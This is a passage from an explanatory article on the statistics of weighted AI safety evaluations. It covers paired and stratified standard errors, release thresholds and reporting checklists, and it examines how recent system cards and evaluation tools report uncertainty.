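Each variance formula still applies with dᵢ in place of yᵢ. Miller recommends this paired analysis for equally weighted questions because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and the shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Here, pairing reduces the stratified standard error of the difference from 0.52 to 0.44 points. The test statistic is the absolute difference divided by its standard error, and values above 1.96 are conventionally significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two models had the same failure rate.

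| Treatment of the weights | Standard error, percentage points | Test statistic | p-value | 95% interval for the change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency formula, raw weights | 0.010 | 60 | practically 0 | −0.65 to −0.61 |
| Rescaled weights | 0.33 | 1.9 | 0.06 | −1.28 to 0.02 |
| Stratified | 0.44 | 1.4 | 0.15 | −1.49 to 0.23 |

A test statistic of 60 would leave readers in no doubt about the improvement. At 1.9, many readers would call the result borderline but lean towards accepting it, and it would be significant in a one-sided test. At 1.4, the evaluator has not shown that the new model fails less often in the traffic, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.5 points in the failure rate to a rise of 0.2.

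Even the 1.4 depends mostly on five ordinary prompts. If the models were equally likely to do better on each prompt, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 38% of the time.

Ignoring the weights changes the result again. The new model fixes 24 failures and adds 11, and McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a p-value of 0.04. Chandrahas includes this test in the evalci library, which has no weight column, so an evaluator who used it here would report a significant improvement. That result is valid for a prompt set in which half the prompts are risky, but most of the changes come from a stratum that makes up 2% of the traffic.

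Miller also gives a shortcut for reports that contain only each model's standard error and the correlation between their scores:

paired variance = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation

When the sample is weighted, the standard error must use the correlation between the two models' weighted rates, which is 0.31 in Case 1. The unweighted correlation between the models' outcomes is higher, at 0.63, because most of their shared failures come from the risky stratum. Using 0.63 would reduce the standard error to 0.34 points and raise the test statistic to 1.8.

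In Case 2, rescaling has the opposite effect. Suppose the new model fixes 60 risky failures and adds 20, and fixes the one ordinary failure but adds another. The failure rate falls by 0.80 points. The test statistic is 1.8 with rescaled weights and 2.6 with the stratified formula, so rescaling would hide a significant improvement.

By Miller's formula for planning an evaluation, the comparison in Case 1 has an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level only if the standard error is no more than the true difference divided by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84). If the true fall is 0.63 points and prompts change as often as they did here, the evaluator needs about 1,900 ordinary prompts. With 500, the chance is about 30%.

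### A release threshold of 1%

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate in the traffic is below 1%. This rule doesn't specify what to do when the 95% interval for the failure rate includes 1%. A cautious version requires the whole interval to be below 1%, while a lenient version blocks the release only if the whole interval is above 1%.

| 95% interval | Old model (rate 1.18%) | New model (rate 0.55%) |
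|---|---|---|
| Frequency formula, raw weights | 1.16–1.20% | 0.54–0.57% |
| Rescaled weights | 0.51–1.85% | 0.09–1.01% |
| Stratified | 0.32–2.04% | 0.01–1.10% |
| Fay–Feuer gamma | 0.48–2.47% | 0.15–1.55% |

With raw frequency weights, both versions block the old model and release the new one, so collecting more data would seem unnecessary. With any of the other intervals, the cautious version blocks both models and the lenient version releases both.

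Near the threshold, small differences between formulas can decide whether the model is released. If the developer uses a one-sided 95% upper limit, as is common when only one direction matters, the new model's limit is 0.94% with rescaled weights and 1.01% with the stratified formula. Only the first would permit the release. The gamma method is more reliable here because only two ordinary prompts failed, and its one-sided limit is 1.38%.

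The developer should therefore fix the estimator, the confidence level and the version of the rule before seeing any results. The developer should also plan the sample size. If the new model's true failure rates equal the observed rates, the evaluator needs about 1,500 ordinary prompts for an 80% chance that the usual 95% interval lies below 1%, and more with the gamma method.

An interval matters less when the result is far from the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biochemistry test for which the company had decided beforehand to investigate further if scores jumped by 30% between models. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and its predecessor 30.97%. Even with only 100 questions, that 1.35-point increase would be more than four standard errors below the threshold.

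On another test in the card, which covered tacit laboratory knowledge, the GPT-5.5 Pro setting scored 81.67% against an expert baseline of 80%. If the questions are a sample from a wider field, this 1.67-point gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if the test has about 2,000 or more questions. Little depended on this result, because OpenAI was already treating the model as "High" capability in biology.

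### Choosing an estimator

The origin of the prompts and their weights determines the estimator. Each choice leaves an assumption that the formula cannot check.

| Origin of the prompts and weights | Estimator | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| True duplicates: each unit of weight is one graded response | Frequency formula | The responses are independent |
| Random draw from a log at known rates | Stratified formula, or the linearised formula for independent draws | The recorded rates are right, and nobody removed prompts afterwards |
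| Existing set, adjusted to resemble a target | Sandwich that includes the weight-fitting equations, or a bootstrap that repeats the adjustment | Prompts with the same measured characteristics fail equally often in the set and the target |
| Emphasis that the evaluator chose | The formula that fits the selection of the prompts, with the emphasis held constant | The evaluator set the emphasis before grading |
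| Fixed benchmark run in full | Fixed-set formula, with at least two responses per prompt | The reader is interested only in these prompts |

The correct variance formula depends on what one unit of weight represents. The frequency formula is right if each unit represents one graded response, but the evaluator needs a sampling formula if it represents one conversation in the log.

An evaluator who knows the sampling rates next needs to know whether the draw fixed the number of prompts in each stratum and whether it sampled related prompts together. Related prompts sampled together require the cluster version of the formula. The table's assumption for an adjusted set is much stronger than its assumption for a random draw, and adding prompts does not make it more likely to hold.

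An evaluation can give some prompts more weight than others even when its data has no column of weights. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a function that computes a score for each group of prompts and then an overall score. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the overall score can be computed over all prompts or as the average of the group scores, which gives every group equal weight regardless of its size. For a sample of 58 risky and 942 ordinary prompts with the failure shares of Case 1, the overall failure rate would be 1.5% over all prompts and 5.5% as the average of the groups, compared with 1.18% for the traffic.

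If the weights give some prompts extra emphasis, the resulting rate reflects the evaluator's priorities, and the report should not call it the service's failure rate.

If a fixed benchmark has only one response per prompt, the evaluator can run the benchmark again, report the score without an error bar, or use Miller's formula and describe the result as uncertainty about a wider population of questions.

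Wherever the prompts came from, the last step is to count the failures in the most heavily weighted group and switch to a small-count method if there are fewer than about ten.

### What to report

A short table is enough to let readers check a weighted result. This is one for Case 1.

| Item | Entry for Case 1 |
|---|---|
| Target population | All 1,000,000 logged conversations, no exclusions |
| Origin and scale of the weights | One over the inclusion probability: 40 for risky prompts, 1,960 for ordinary ones; sum 1,000,000 |
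| Strata | 20,000 risky and 980,000 ordinary conversations; 500 drawn from each without replacement |
| Clusters | None; each conversation drawn separately |
| Estimator | Stratified variance with finite-population correction; gamma method for the interval |
| Software | Package, version and the options for weights, strata and clusters |
| Weighted failure rate | 1.18%, standard error 0.44 points, 95% interval 0.48–2.47% |
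| Effective sample size | 520 by Kish's formula; 610 from the stratified standard error |
| Failures per stratum | 50 of 500 risky, 5 of 500 ordinary |
| Unweighted failure rate | 5.5% |

The most useful entries are the size, number of prompts and number of failures for each stratum. With these six numbers, anyone can recompute every standard error in the first table of this comparison. Readers can also see from the failure counts that the estimate depends mainly on five prompts. The effective sample size needs a label naming the method used, because the two methods can give very different values. In Case 2, they give 610 and about 4,150. The gap between the weighted and unweighted rates indicates how much the result depends on the weights.

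A report comparing two models should also give the numbers of fixed and added failures in each stratum. Readers need these counts to compute the paired standard error and cannot derive them from the two models' failure rates alone.

Seidenberg, Moser and West published a checklist of this kind for survey researchers in 2023. NCHS's *Preferred Reporting Items for Complex Sample Survey Analysis* (2024) fills in the checklist's 17 items for one of the agency's online surveys. The entries list the population and the groups it excludes, the columns that hold the weights, strata and clusters, the variance method, suitable software and the treatment of strata with only one sampled unit. NCHS also warns that formulas for simple random samples will generally make the standard errors too small.

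Reporting the details makes mistakes easier to find. For example, the NCHS summary gives the sample size as 8,375 adults, but the sample's two panels have 4,142 and 4,563. These add up to 8,705, which is the figure in the document's detailed table.

In *A Checklist for Assessing the Analysis Documentation for Public-Use Complex Sample Survey*, Kolenikov, West and Lugtig (2020) advise data providers to document the design settings that an analyst has to enter into statistical software. An AI developer that shares graded prompts with outside researchers could do the same.

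### Current reports and tools

The GPT-5.5 system card, like the GPT-5.4 card, separates results on deliberately difficult prompts from results on representative traffic. For the representative results, it identifies the source of the conversations, explains how OpenAI generated and graded the new responses, and acknowledges that the estimates can have significant biases. It estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, but the accompanying text does not give a sample size or a method for computing intervals. For a uniform sample, the standard error of this estimate would be 0.024 percentage points with 10,000 turns and 0.007 with 100,000.

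The card also states that most declines on the difficult prompts are not statistically significant, but it doesn't name the test or the categories with significant declines. For extremism, the share of acceptable responses fell from 1.000 to 0.925. That could mean 3 new failures in 40 prompts, which a paired test would not distinguish from chance (p = 0.25), or 30 in 400, which would be very strong evidence of a decline. Failure counts would show which is the case. The evaluator should also correct for multiple comparisons, because with nine independent tests there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing had changed. Chandrahas's evalci applies such corrections automatically when it compares several models.

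In its bias evaluation, OpenAI uses prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, then divides the measured rate by 10 to estimate the rate in deployment. This does not affect comparisons between models on this test, because the factor cancels. However, an interval for the deployment rate that is also divided by 10 omits uncertainty about the factor, which could easily be the larger source of error. For disallowed content, Williams and colleagues found ratios between difficult prompts and production that ranged from about 60 to 330 across just two categories.

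Inspect's documentation lists a cluster label but no weights among the arguments to its functions for standard errors and confidence intervals. The clustered Wilson interval uses the Korn–Graubard effective sample size, capped at the actual number of prompts. If all responses pass or all fail, it uses the actual number of prompts instead.

An evaluator can still get the stratified result with little work. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains how to apply a metric separately to groups of prompts. In Case 1, the standard errors for the two strata are 1.34 and 0.45 points, which the stratified formula combines into 0.44 points. The guide also explains how to write a custom metric, which could read the weights and strata from the data stored with each prompt.

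The guide's example clusters questions by subject category. This is appropriate if another version of the benchmark would cover different subjects, but if the same subjects would always appear, they are strata rather than clusters.

Shared databases could make these details easier to find. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for evaluation results and a public repository that held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. The format has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, a general field for additional details, and an optional file with the result on each prompt. The repository accepts incomplete records and keeps conflicting ones. Two evaluators could therefore submit Case 1, one with a standard error of 0.011 and the other with 0.44, and a reader would need to know the variance method to tell which to use. A file with each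 prompt's outcome, weight and stratum would let the reader recompute the standard error.

Most public results lack even more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature. The median benchmark had entries in only 10.7% of its documentation fields. These figures do not measure how often reports omit weights or variance methods. But 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one organisation, so readers can rarely check an error bar against a second evaluation.
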